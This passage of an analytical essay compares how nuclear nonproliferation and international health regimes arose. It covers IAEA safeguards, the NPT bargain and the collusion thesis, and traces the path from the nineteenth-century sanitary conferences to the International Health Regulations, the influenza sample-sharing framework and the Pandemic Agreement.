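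India led the resistance to safeguards. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme, objected that inspections would fall on poor countries that needed help, while countries with their own uranium and expertise, including those making bombs, would escape them. He also said the system would not work, because a country could accept inspection of a reactor built with the agency's help and use what it learned there in a second, uninspected programme. India and the Soviet Union particularly disliked a clause that would have let the agency decide what happened to the plutonium produced in a country's reactors.

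The final text was a compromise that lets a country keep the plutonium it needs for research or for its reactors, under continued safeguards, and lets the agency ask it to deposit the rest. In October 1956 a conference of 81 states adopted the Statute with no votes against.

Nobody blocked the agency, since the great powers did not have to open any weapons plants and India could avoid inspection by doing without the agency's help. Exporters also gained something. A supplier that alone insisted on inspections could lose orders to one that did not, and a common inspectorate would reduce that risk if the other suppliers used it. But the agency owned no mines, ran no enrichment plants, and had little to inspect in its first years. Its first safeguards applied to a small Japanese research reactor, after Japan asked the agency for three tons of uranium.

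### Moscow changes sides

For several years the Soviet Union helped keep safeguards weak. It was courting India and other newly independent countries, which regarded inspectors as a Western intrusion. It also gave China a great deal of nuclear help between 1955 and 1959 without asking for inspections. The IAEA's board adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, covering only small reactors, over Soviet and Indian objections.

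In 1963 the Soviet delegates began to support safeguards, and the board extended them to large reactors the next year. In 1965 it unanimously approved a broader system. Historians have to infer the Soviet reasons largely from the timing. China had quarrelled with Moscow and was about to test a bomb that Soviet engineers had helped it build, and West Germany was planning a large nuclear industry. Moscow had seen inspectors as a Western intrusion into countries it wanted as friends, but now most of the plants they visited would belong to allies of the United States.

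### A treaty to keep others out

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. The main obstacle after that was NATO's planned Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several member countries, including West Germany. American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would keep the West Germans from wanting their own bombs. Soviet officials saw it as a way for West Germans to get nuclear weapons, and they would not sign a treaty that allowed it.

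In the autumn of 1966 the two governments agreed that nuclear states would promise not to hand over weapons, or control of them, to anyone. Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, which was already fading. But American bombs could stay in West Germany in American custody, and the allies got a committee to discuss nuclear plans. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany, while the West Europeans preferred their own inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The final text assigns inspections to the IAEA but lets Euratom negotiate on behalf of its members.

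Moscow's reasons are unusually well documented. In the review forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could cause a third world war. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might be useful against China.

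### The collusion thesis

Political scientists used to explain the NPT either as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced everyone else to go without the bomb, or as a grand bargain, in which other states gave it up in exchange for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two explanations using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

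They argue that forcing dozens of countries to give up the bomb would be too expensive even for a superpower. But most governments would rather live in a world with few nuclear states than join an expensive arms race, provided their rivals also stay out. These governments comply willingly, which leaves only a few determined states to coerce. The superpowers had to do that together, because if Washington alone pressured an ally, Moscow could gain by offering that ally protection or technology, and vice versa.

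Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached the understanding in private, sometimes hid it, and put the burden on other states. They date the change to the 1960s, after both superpowers had seen that an ally's bomb could damage an alliance. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China became a rival of the Soviet Union. To test the theory, they gathered data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

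Their mechanism is plausible, and later practice supports part of it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) explains that sanctions work better when several great powers impose them, because the target loses access to materials and markets in several countries at once. The theory is less convincing as an account of the history. Röhrlich asks how it explains earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the IAEA and the 1963 test ban. One answer is that these required very little of the superpowers, since neither stopped them from sharing weapons with their allies.

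Nuti raises a more serious objection, that both superpowers opposed the spread of the bomb only when nothing more urgent was at stake. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help, US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to the Pakistani bomb programme but would "set that aside for the time being". This limits the collusion thesis without refuting it, because the superpowers still enforced the rules when doing so served their interests.

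### Guarantees and pressure

The superpowers also worked to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, calls the arrangement transactional, because a country that wanted protection from NATO or the Soviet Union had to give up its nuclear ambitions. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the mid-1970s, Washington made clear that the alliance was at risk, and Seoul cancelled the order. The Soviet Union required its allies to send back used reactor fuel, from which they might have extracted plutonium.

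A forecast from 1963 makes it possible to check how much protection mattered. That February, Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, sent President Kennedy a secret list of eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years.

| Country on McNamara's list | Protection by a nuclear power in the 1960s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet alliance, dead in practice | Tested in 1964 |
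| Israel | No formal guarantee | Built a bomb by about 1967 |
| India | None | Tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | None | Built bombs from about 1980, later dismantled them |
| West Germany | NATO | Signed the NPT in 1969 |
| Japan | American alliance | Signed in 1970 |
| Australia | American alliance | Signed in 1970 |
| Sweden | None, officially neutral | Signed in 1968 |

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, all four that built the bomb lacked a dependable protector, and three of the four that did not build it had one. But eight countries is a small sample, and the list leaves out Britain and France, which had already built bombs as American allies. An alliance was evidently not always enough for a country that could afford its own weapons and doubted that others would fight for it.

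It is also unclear which part of an alliance kept allies from seeking nuclear weapons. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers, wonders how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed there. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, concludes that the troops were crucial to making the promise believable. He also finds that preventing a nuclear programme was easier than stopping one already under way, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence on the United States did more to stop a programme than military threats did.

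### Whether mutual vulnerability came first

Nuti argues that Washington began to put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of alliance politics because its allies' decisions had begun to endanger American cities. In the 1950s the Soviet Union could do little damage to those cities, so the United States could share some control over its weapons with its allies at less risk to itself. When members of Congress inspected American bases in Europe in 1960, they found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, a rash decision by an ally might lead to the destruction of American cities too. In Nuti's view, the crises over Berlin and Cuba taught the American and Soviet governments how dangerous this was, and the treaty followed from their wish to stabilise Europe.

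The dates only partly support mutual vulnerability as the explanation. The IAEA's Statute took effect in July 1957, a few weeks before the first successful Soviet test of a missile able to reach America, so creating an inspectorate did not require mutual vulnerability. The NPT did come after mutual vulnerability, but before the Soviet Union caught up in numbers of long-range weapons around 1970, so vulnerability explains the treaty better than the "strategic parity" that Nuti also mentions. The Soviet Union had been open to American attack since the 1940s but changed its mind about safeguards only in 1963, so China and West Germany explain the Soviet timing better than vulnerability does. For the American change, it is hard to separate the effect of vulnerability from that of the French and Chinese bombs, because all of them arrived within a few years.

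Other writers look for the causes of restraint in the countries that went without the bomb. Price alone does not seem to explain it. McNamara expected the cost to fall by a factor of between two and five, and few countries built a bomb even as the number able to pay for one kept growing. If the drawbacks of building a bomb explain restraint, they must include political penalties such as sanctions and lost alliances, many of which the great powers imposed.

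Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, emphasise threats. They argue that a state wants the bomb when it faces serious danger without a reliable ally, and gets it only if it is strong enough, or well enough protected, to deter an attack on the unfinished programme. The book opens with a remark by Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy was then secretly learning to enrich uranium, though officially for submarines.

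Robichaud thinks that norms, meaning shared beliefs about what a respectable state does, may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. Sweden is probably the best case for this view. It had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, a dangerous neighbour and no formal ally, yet it gave up its programme in the 1960s. Public opposition was strong, but the bomb would also have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and some Swedish planners assumed that the United States would help in a war anyway.

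Norms help to explain why so many countries joined the NPT and stayed in it, but not why the treaty appeared when it did. The General Assembly endorsed the Irish proposal in 1961 with no votes against, but negotiators had no agreed text on transferring weapons until Washington and Moscow settled the question of West Germany five years later.

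## Why governments let health bodies warn but not inspect

In the 1960s Washington and Moscow both stood to gain from nuclear inspections, which would mostly take place in other countries. Nineteenth-century efforts against epidemics had no such powerful backers. Britain, the leading trading power, wanted ports to interfere with ships as little as possible. For about forty years European governments could not agree on rules that suited both Britain and the Mediterranean ports that feared infection.

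### What quarantine cost

Cholera spread out of India in 1817 and reached western Europe in the early 1830s. In 1832 it killed 21,000 people in Paris (Prabhu 2021, *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy*). Ports responded by quarantining ships, passengers and cargo until the danger seemed over. Each port set its own rules, so merchants could not tell how long a voyage would take. According to Fidler, their complaints helped push governments into diplomacy.

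France proposed common rules for the Mediterranean ports in 1838. According to *Correspondence Respecting the Quarantine Laws. Presented to Parliament*, a notice from 1846, Britain agreed at once, but Austria raised difficulties. When Britain revived the idea in 1843, Austria wanted medical advice before any conference met.

The first International Sanitary Conference opened in Paris in August 1851. Twelve states each sent a doctor and a diplomat, who met 48 times over six months and drafted a convention, but only four states ratified it. *The 1851 International Sanitary Conference and the Construction of an International Sphere* (Rangel de Almeida, 2012), a doctoral thesis, describes the talks as "sovereignty bargains", in which governments gave up some control over their own rules to get something they wanted more. The states that favoured free trade accepted quarantine and worked to limit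 its use rather than abolish it.

### Forty years without a convention

Britain's opposition to quarantine hardened as its trade grew. England officially gave up quarantine against cholera in 1873, according to the port doctor William Collingridge's 1897 lectures, *Quarantine*. Officials instead inspected and disinfected suspect ships, moved the sick to hospital and let everyone else go. This system depended on early warning, so Britain had good reason to want news of outbreaks abroad but no reason to let foreign ports detain its ships.

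At the Rome conference of 1885, most delegates protested against the free passage that Britain gave its own ships through the Suez Canal. Britain then withdrew from the debates, as Huber (2020) describes in *Pandemics and the politics of difference*.

Doctors also disagreed about how cholera spread. Quarantine makes sense only if travellers carry the disease, and many experts thought it came from bad air or local soil. The London doctor John Snow had traced it to drinking water by 1855, and Robert Koch identified the microbe in the 1880s, but the soil theory of the Bavarian scientist Max von Pettenkofer stayed influential for years. The dispute was partly about money. In Rome the British delegates blocked "theoretical discussions" of what caused cholera, according to *Adrien Proust*, an article about one of the French delegates. The mistaken theory led to the better policy, because people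 who blamed filth cleaned up their cities.

A third obstacle was sovereignty, which came up most clearly in Washington in 1881. The United States proposed something close to foreign inspection, with American consuls certifying the health of ships before they left foreign ports for the United States. *Cholera Quarantine and Territorial Sovereignty in the Age of Imperialism* (Howland, 2016) describes the objections. Spain's delegate, Rafael Cervera, said that an American official who could overrule a Spanish certificate in a Spanish port would infringe Spain's sovereignty. France's delegate pointed out that consuls had neither the authority nor the training.

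The delegates settled on a weaker rule, under which local officials would issue the certificates and consuls could endorse them. The delegates also approved offices in Vienna and Havana to collect news of epidemics, although some governments disliked that this would make filthy ports harder to hide. The conference's final act never became a treaty, so none of these measures ever bound any government.

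Howland concludes that the defence of national territory, more than bad science, explains the delay. But governments had founded a telegraph union in 1865 and a postal union in 1874 with little trouble, and those also required members to change their laws. Nearly every country gained from faster mail, while a common quarantine would have burdened some countries much more than others. Governments probably used sovereignty as an argument against rules that would hurt their interests.

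### What the conventions of the 1890s were for

The conference in Venice in January 1892 produced the first convention to take effect. It let a steamship pass through the Suez Canal "in quarantine", without touching the shore, if it carried a doctor and a disinfecting stove. Infected ships had to telegraph ahead to their next port. A health council in Alexandria ran the system, and only four of its members were Egyptian. Egypt was also to raise much of the money, and its delegate, Boutros Pacha, complained, "You make of Egypt a sentry to safeguard Europe."

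An 1894 convention dealt mainly with Muslim pilgrims travelling to and from Mecca. About 15,000 pilgrims had died of cholera in 1865, and European officials had treated the pilgrimage as a source of infection ever since. The main quarantine station, al-Tur on the Red Sea, dated from 1877. Pilgrims there had to strip, wash and hand over their belongings for disinfection, and they stayed until at least fifteen days after the last case. Its designers had planned for up to 6,000 people, but it held more than 12,000 in 1893. Huber contrasts this with the steamers, where first-class passengers could expect to pass without inconvenience.

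Historians disagree about why governments finally signed the conventions. Norman Howard-Jones, who wrote the standard history of the conferences for WHO in 1975, thought ignorance about disease had doomed the early meetings. Fidler also gives some credit to germ theory, which let diplomats write better-informed rules. Rangel de Almeida objects that Howard-Jones picks out the ideas that later proved right and tells the story as their triumph. Howland adds that delegates still doubted Koch's microbe in 1892, 1893 and 1894. He thinks the conventions succeeded because the European powers could impose them on a weak Ottoman Empire and on pilgrims who had no say.

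The dates count against the idea that settled science came first, but science still helped by making cheaper precautions possible. Delegates in Venice presented steam sterilisation, laboratory tests and medical inspection as ways to reduce quarantine and protect commerce, according to *The past and present of pandemic management*. Britain could accept rules of that kind.

The policing of pilgrims explains the 1894 convention well, but not the 1893 Dresden convention, which covered Europe's own frontiers and obliged governments to notify one another of cholera. The Dresden convention followed an epidemic that had killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg. So trade seems the best explanation for the timing, while imperial power explains who faced the strictest measures.

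International health inspection therefore existed for a time, on Egyptian and Ottoman soil. It applied to weaker countries but not to strong ones, as did the early plans for the IAEA, which Homi Bhabha attacked for that reason. It did not survive the loss of European control. The last sanitary conference, in Paris in 1938, transferred the Alexandria council's work to the Egyptian government.

### From a news office to the World Health Organization

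In 1907 governments agreed to set up a permanent office in Paris, the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, to distribute information about disease. It could not order a government to do anything. *International health work* (2011) notes that the office's founders did not mean it to act against disease, unlike the regional bureau that countries in the Americas had created in 1902.

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, might have absorbed the Paris office, but France refused to allow it, as did the United States, which never joined the League. The League therefore built its own health organisation, with a committee of twelve to twenty experts and a small staff. By 1937, 31 countries had officially adopted the committee's standards for sera, vitamins and hormones, because doctors everywhere needed a dose to mean the same thing. From 1925, a bureau in Singapore gathered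 reports of disease from Asian ports and broadcast them. The League's malaria experts could train doctors and advise governments, but they had neither the money nor the authority to run large campaigns.

Representatives of 61 states signed the Constitution of WHO in New York in July 1946, and the organisation began work in 1948. Governments gave it a much wider purpose than the Paris office had, but Article 2 lets it provide emergency aid only if a government requests or accepts it.

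The WHO Constitution's main innovation was to change how rules became binding. Under the old conventions, each government had to ratify every new text. *International Sanitary Convention for preventing the introduction and spread of the Plague*, signed in 1897, for example, gave its signatories a year to deposit their ratifications in Rome. Article 21 of the Constitution allows the World Health Assembly to adopt regulations on five technical subjects, including quarantine and "other procedures" against the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, these regulations bind member states unless they opt out, a rule that still applies to the IHR.

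Governments were now bound unless they opted out, which made it much easier to bring everyone under one set of rules. As written, "other procedures" might even include inspections. But a government can opt out of a rule by sending a letter, so the Assembly has good reason to avoid rules that many governments would dislike.

### What a government loses by reporting

A health body that can only warn depends on governments to report outbreaks, and a government that reports one may lose a lot of money. In 1991 Peru reported cholera, and other countries stopped buying its fish and fruit. WHO estimated the cost to Peru, including lost tourism, at about $770 million. An early report mostly benefits other countries, which get time to prepare.

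A simple model shows when silence pays. Let *L* be the loss from trade and travel bans if the government reports now, and *A* the value of the foreign help it would receive. Let *p* be the chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway, and *H* the loss if that happens after the government has kept quiet. A government that cares only about these costs reports when

*L* − *A* < *p* × *H*

Suppose reporting an outbreak would bring bans that cost a government 100 and help worth 10, while late discovery of an unreported outbreak would cost it 150. The government reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 60%. Many outbreaks die out by themselves, so it may reasonably think the chance is lower. The model leaves out important factors, such as local officials who hide bad news from their superiors and whom international rules hardly affect.

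The International Health Regulations of 1969 tried to reduce *L* by limiting the restrictions other countries could place on travellers and goods. In return, governments were supposed to report cholera, plague and yellow fever. They often exceeded the limits and failed to report outbreaks. In 1970, when Guinea would not report cholera, WHO announced the outbreak itself, although the regulations gave it no clear power to do so.

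### What the 2005 regulations changed

The International Health Regulations (IHR) of 2005, which governments finished after SARS, no longer list only a few diseases. A government must assess any unusual event and notify WHO if at least two of four things are true: the event is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on trade or travel. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the main provisions in their revised text.

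| Article | What it provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A government notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event | The government makes the assessment |
| 9 | WHO may use unofficial reports; other states report cases that cross their borders | WHO must consult the government concerned before acting |
| 10 | The government must answer WHO's questions within 24 hours | The answers come from the government itself |
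| 12 | WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency even if the government disagrees | WHO's recommendations are not binding |
| 13 | WHO can send expert teams | The government has to ask for them or accept them |
| 43 | A government that seriously disrupts traffic must justify this to WHO | WHO can only ask it to reconsider |

The most important change was probably Article 9, which raises *p*. WHO has estimated that more than 60% of first outbreak reports come from unofficial sources such as news media and doctors' networks. A government that expects WHO to hear anyway has less to gain from keeping quiet. Article 10 raises *H* a little, because WHO can share what it knows with other states if a government refuses its help in assessing a serious outbreak.

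Under the IHR, unlike in the nuclear regime, "verification" means that a government itself confirms to WHO what is happening on its territory. The inspectors mentioned in the regulations are national officials who examine ships, luggage and cargo.

The start of COVID-19 shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases without a formal notification, from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for information the next day and received some on 3 January, after the deadline. The Chinese authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO had no way to go to the hospitals and find out sooner.

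### Closing borders against advice

The other half of the bargain is that countries that report outbreaks should lose less, which depends on how the governments of unaffected countries respond. Those governments have a poor record. After WHO declared its first international emergency, over the 2009 influenza pandemic, several members ignored its recommendations, according to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*.

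The best count of states exceeding WHO's travel advice comes from the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when WHO advised against general travel bans. In *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) looked up the rules of all 196 states party to the IHR. They searched government, travel and news websites, wrote to embassies to fill gaps and resolve contradictions, and got usable data for 187 states. Of these, 43 (23%) barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 (8%) imposed other substantial restrictions, such as requiring a medical certificate. Almost a third therefore went well beyond WHO's advice. The researchers searched in 2015, so they may have missed bans that governments had already lifted.

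Canada and Australia, both rich countries with good hospitals, were among those that stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. Canada had itself suffered from a WHO travel warning during SARS.

Nearly every country closed its borders in response to COVID-19. When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. By late April, the World Tourism Organization found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked. WHO had conceded by then that early restrictions could buy a few days to prepare, so some closures were within its advice, at least at the start.

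Governments are unlikely to give up a measure that protects their voters, so it matters whether closures work. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, used a model of travel between cities to study the closure of Wuhan on 23 January. They estimated that it delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but cut cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. In the model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China did little in the longer run unless transmission also fell sharply.

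Shiraef and colleagues (2022), in *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, collected data on more than 1,000 border closures from 2020 and 2021. They compared countries that closed their borders with similar ones that did not, controlling for domestic lockdowns. They found no evidence that the closures reduced the spread, while lockdowns were strongly associated with fewer cases. This is useful evidence about the average closure, but governments often closed borders when the virus was already inside or when they expected the outbreak to get worse, and matching similar countries cannot fully correct for that. New Zealand, an island country that closed its border early and required returning citizens to quarantine, recorded only about 25 COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

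Closing the border can pay off for a few countries that act early and strictly, and a minister can't rule out in advance that theirs will be one of them. Voters can also see a border closure. WHO therefore can't promise a government that other countries won't respond harshly if it reports an outbreak.

South African scientists reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day. The European Union and the United States followed within days, although the variant was already in Europe. WHO objected to the bans, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that they punished the country for its skill in detecting the variant.

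### Why there are still no inspectors

A stronger health regime could give international teams the right to visit the site of an outbreak. This right would help most when a government is hiding something. The international team that investigated the origins of COVID-19 in Wuhan arrived only in January 2021, about a year after the outbreak began, and on terms that WHO had to negotiate with China.

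A right for health bodies to inspect is harder to get than nuclear inspections for three reasons. Outbreaks can start anywhere, so the great powers could not easily exempt themselves, as they did in the NPT. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about an outbreak without going in, since sick people travel and doctors talk, whereas a hidden enrichment plant is much harder to detect from outside. And if reporting a disease could bring in foreign inspectors, some governments would have one more reason not to report. Letting inspectors come uninvited, based on unofficial news, would partly solve that problem, but governments are least willing to admit inspectors of that kind.

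After COVID-19, the United States came close to proposing a right to inspect. In January 2022 it suggested that a government should have 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's help, and should make reasonable efforts to let experts visit relevant sites or explain why not, which would still have let it say no. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the American initiative with starting the revision of the regulations, to which other governments soon added more than 300 proposals.

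The World Health Assembly adopted a much shorter set of amendments on 1 June 2024, without the 48-hour deadline or the visits. They strengthened Article 10, so that WHO "should", rather than "may", tell other states about a serious outbreak if a government refuses to cooperate. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require WHO to work for fairer access to vaccines and medicines. Governments must name a national authority to coordinate the regulations at home. A new committee of states will oversee how members carry out the rules, but Health Policy Watch describes it as "non-punitive". The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, judged that the amendments gave WHO no new powers.

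The amendments took effect for most members on 19 September 2025, but eleven states had rejected them. One was the United States, which has since left WHO. Its health secretary and secretary of state said the amendments "risk undermining our sovereign right" to decide on health policy, 9colonne reported. Argentina, Israel and Italy also seem to have had political objections.

The other seven, including Germany and Canada, mainly needed more time because their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first. In 2022 governments had shortened the period for opting out from eighteen months to ten so that future amendments would take effect sooner. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* called the agreement "a historic result in global health policy", but Germany then had to reject it by the deadline to give its parliament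 more time.

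## What states received in return for accepting limits

After COVID-19, the United States wanted foreign experts to reach outbreak sites sooner, while many poorer countries wanted a guaranteed supply of vaccines. Each side had something the other needed, so they could trade. The nuclear powers had offered a similar trade to states without the bomb in the 1960s.

In an exchange of this kind, a state accepts a duty, such as admitting inspectors or handing over virus samples, and gets something of value for it. Each side also needs some way to make the other keep its word. *Leverage* means the ability to withhold something that the other side wants and can't easily get elsewhere. Let *V* be what a state gains by joining, *W* what it could get without joining, and *C* the cost of the duty. If nothing else matters to it, the state has reason to join, and to stay, when

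*V* − *W* > *C*

Suppliers can increase what a state gains by joining, either by offering members more or by agreeing not to sell to outsiders. The claim that these institutions could not have been founded without such an exchange would be wrong if states had accepted the same duty for nothing, or for goods they could have had anyway.

### The terms of the NPT

| Article | Who is bound | What the treaty provides |
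|---|---|---|
| I | States with the bomb | They may not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them |
| II | States without it | They may not make or accept nuclear weapons |
| III | States without it; all exporters | The first accept IAEA safeguards; exporters sell them nuclear material and special equipment only under safeguards |
| IV | All parties | They have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others must do so |
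| VI | All parties | They must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All parties | They may leave on three months' notice |

Articles IV and VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contain most of what states without the bomb received. The drafts that Washington and Moscow submitted in August 1967 recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy but included no duty to help other states develop it, and they mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. That September Mexico, one of the states without the bomb, proposed making both assistance and disarmament duties, and the superpowers accepted much of the proposal.

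The superpowers promised little under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament. World stocks have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made their own agreements.

States without nuclear weapons had the most leverage before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They regained some in 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to extend it beyond its first 25 years. The parties extended it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Since then, a dissatisfied party has had little to threaten except leaving, and its neighbours might then feel free to leave too.

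Article IV has produced more. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps poorer members with cancer treatment, farming, water and, in some cases, nuclear power. American officials still point to Article IV, as Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford did in a speech to an IAEA conference (Ford 2018, *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*).

The technology probably did not bring many states into the treaty, though. The IAEA gives this aid to its members whether or not they have joined the NPT, and Pakistan, which has not joined, has long received it. Until 1992 most exporters would also sell a reactor to a state outside the treaty if it accepted safeguards on that one reactor. By the time they stopped, most states had already joined. In the inequality, *W* was nearly as large as *V* for two decades. Many governments must have had other reasons to join, such as wanting their neighbours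 to stay without the bomb, or else the duty seemed a very small burden to them.

### Whether the aid spread the bomb

Giving states nuclear technology in return for restraint could also make them more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested this with data on IAEA aid projects since 1972. They expected some aid to make a weapons programme cheaper, and therefore more likely. They found that aid related to the *nuclear fuel cycle*, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, was a statistically significant and sizeable factor in states' decisions to seek the bomb.

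An earlier study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann similarly found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. It covered more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000.

Neither result proves that the help caused the programmes. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to request fuel-cycle projects, and researchers can't observe its intentions. Few states have sought the bomb since 1972, so a few cases can change the estimate considerably. Still, the finding gives the IAEA reason to examine requests for fuel-cycle aid more closely than requests for radiotherapy machines.

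A country that seeks a bomb may not be able to build one. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's capacity to make weapons. Cooperation gives scientists contacts abroad and more independence from their government, which some of them use to leave the country.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear power programme gives a country skills useful for building a bomb, but thinks the political effects usually outweigh them. Foreign governments watch such a country more closely, and sanctions hurt it more because it needs imported fuel and parts. He adds that these checks exist largely because officials feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb, so their fear helped to prevent that outcome. If Miller is right, nuclear technology was more useful as something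 suppliers could take away than as a reward for joining.

### Withholding reactor fuel

India's nuclear power station at Tarapur shows how much leverage a fuel supplier can have and how it can lose it. The United States built the station in the 1960s and supplied its enriched uranium, which India could not then make for itself. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to states that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, and American deliveries ended. But in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel, and the station kept running without India changing its policy.

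The exporters' 1992 rule on safeguards closed off most of these alternatives. Suppliers' hold over a buyer weakens again if the buyer learns to enrich its own uranium, so Washington has tried to prevent that. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) describes the American proposals, including a "Gold Standard" agreement under which a buyer of American nuclear technology gives up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009. Other buyers have resisted them, arguing that the terms infringe their rights under Article IV.

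Taking away aid is a much weaker threat. In 2007 the IAEA's board suspended 22 aid projects in Iran, which went on enriching uranium.

### Indonesia and the influenza viruses

Poorer countries often have the virus samples that richer countries need for vaccines. For more than fifty years, laboratories around the world sent influenza viruses free of charge to a network run by WHO. Its experts chose strains for vaccines and passed them to companies, which sold the vaccines mostly in rich countries.

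Early in 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that was killing more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia had no guarantee of getting any. She argued that the viruses belonged to Indonesia, drawing on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their biological resources. Her critics replied that without the samples nobody could tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people.

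Both were right, and that gave Indonesia leverage. Vaccine makers worked from actual viruses, and old samples lost their value as H5N1 changed. Four years of talks followed. The 2009 influenza pandemic struck midway through them, and rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance.

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A company that wants viruses from WHO's network has to sign a contract with WHO first. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two commitments from a list:

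- to donate a share of its vaccine to WHO as it comes off the line in a pandemic, normally at least 10%;
- to reserve a similar share for WHO at affordable prices;
- to donate antiviral drugs, or to reserve them at affordable prices;
- to license its technology to makers in developing countries, either on fair terms or free of royalties.

Companies that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, half the network's estimated cost in 2010.

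Influenza suits this kind of contract unusually well because vaccine makers need new strains from the network every year for their ordinary business, so they can't sign once and then abandon the agreement. But the framework covers only influenza strains that could cause a pandemic. It is also unclear whether a company has to sign if it works from a published genetic sequence and never asks for the virus.

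### What COVID-19 added

WHO had no such contracts for coronaviruses when COVID-19 arrived. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days later without a sample of the virus.

Rich countries then bought most of the early doses. Canada ordered about ten per resident. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* (2026) reports that developing countries at first could not get vaccines even for health workers. COVAX, the international scheme for buying vaccines jointly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion, partly because India, its main source, stopped exports that spring to vaccinate its own people.

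Namibia's delegate told the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that developing countries had buried their dead "while vaccines sat unused in warehouses elsewhere". Most of the demands these countries have made since are meant to prevent a repeat.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In committee on 19 May 2025, the day before the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia, Iran and Israel. Third World Network (2025), which campaigns for developing countries, reports that some abstained because the annex was unfinished or their own procedures were incomplete, and others because they disliked the text.

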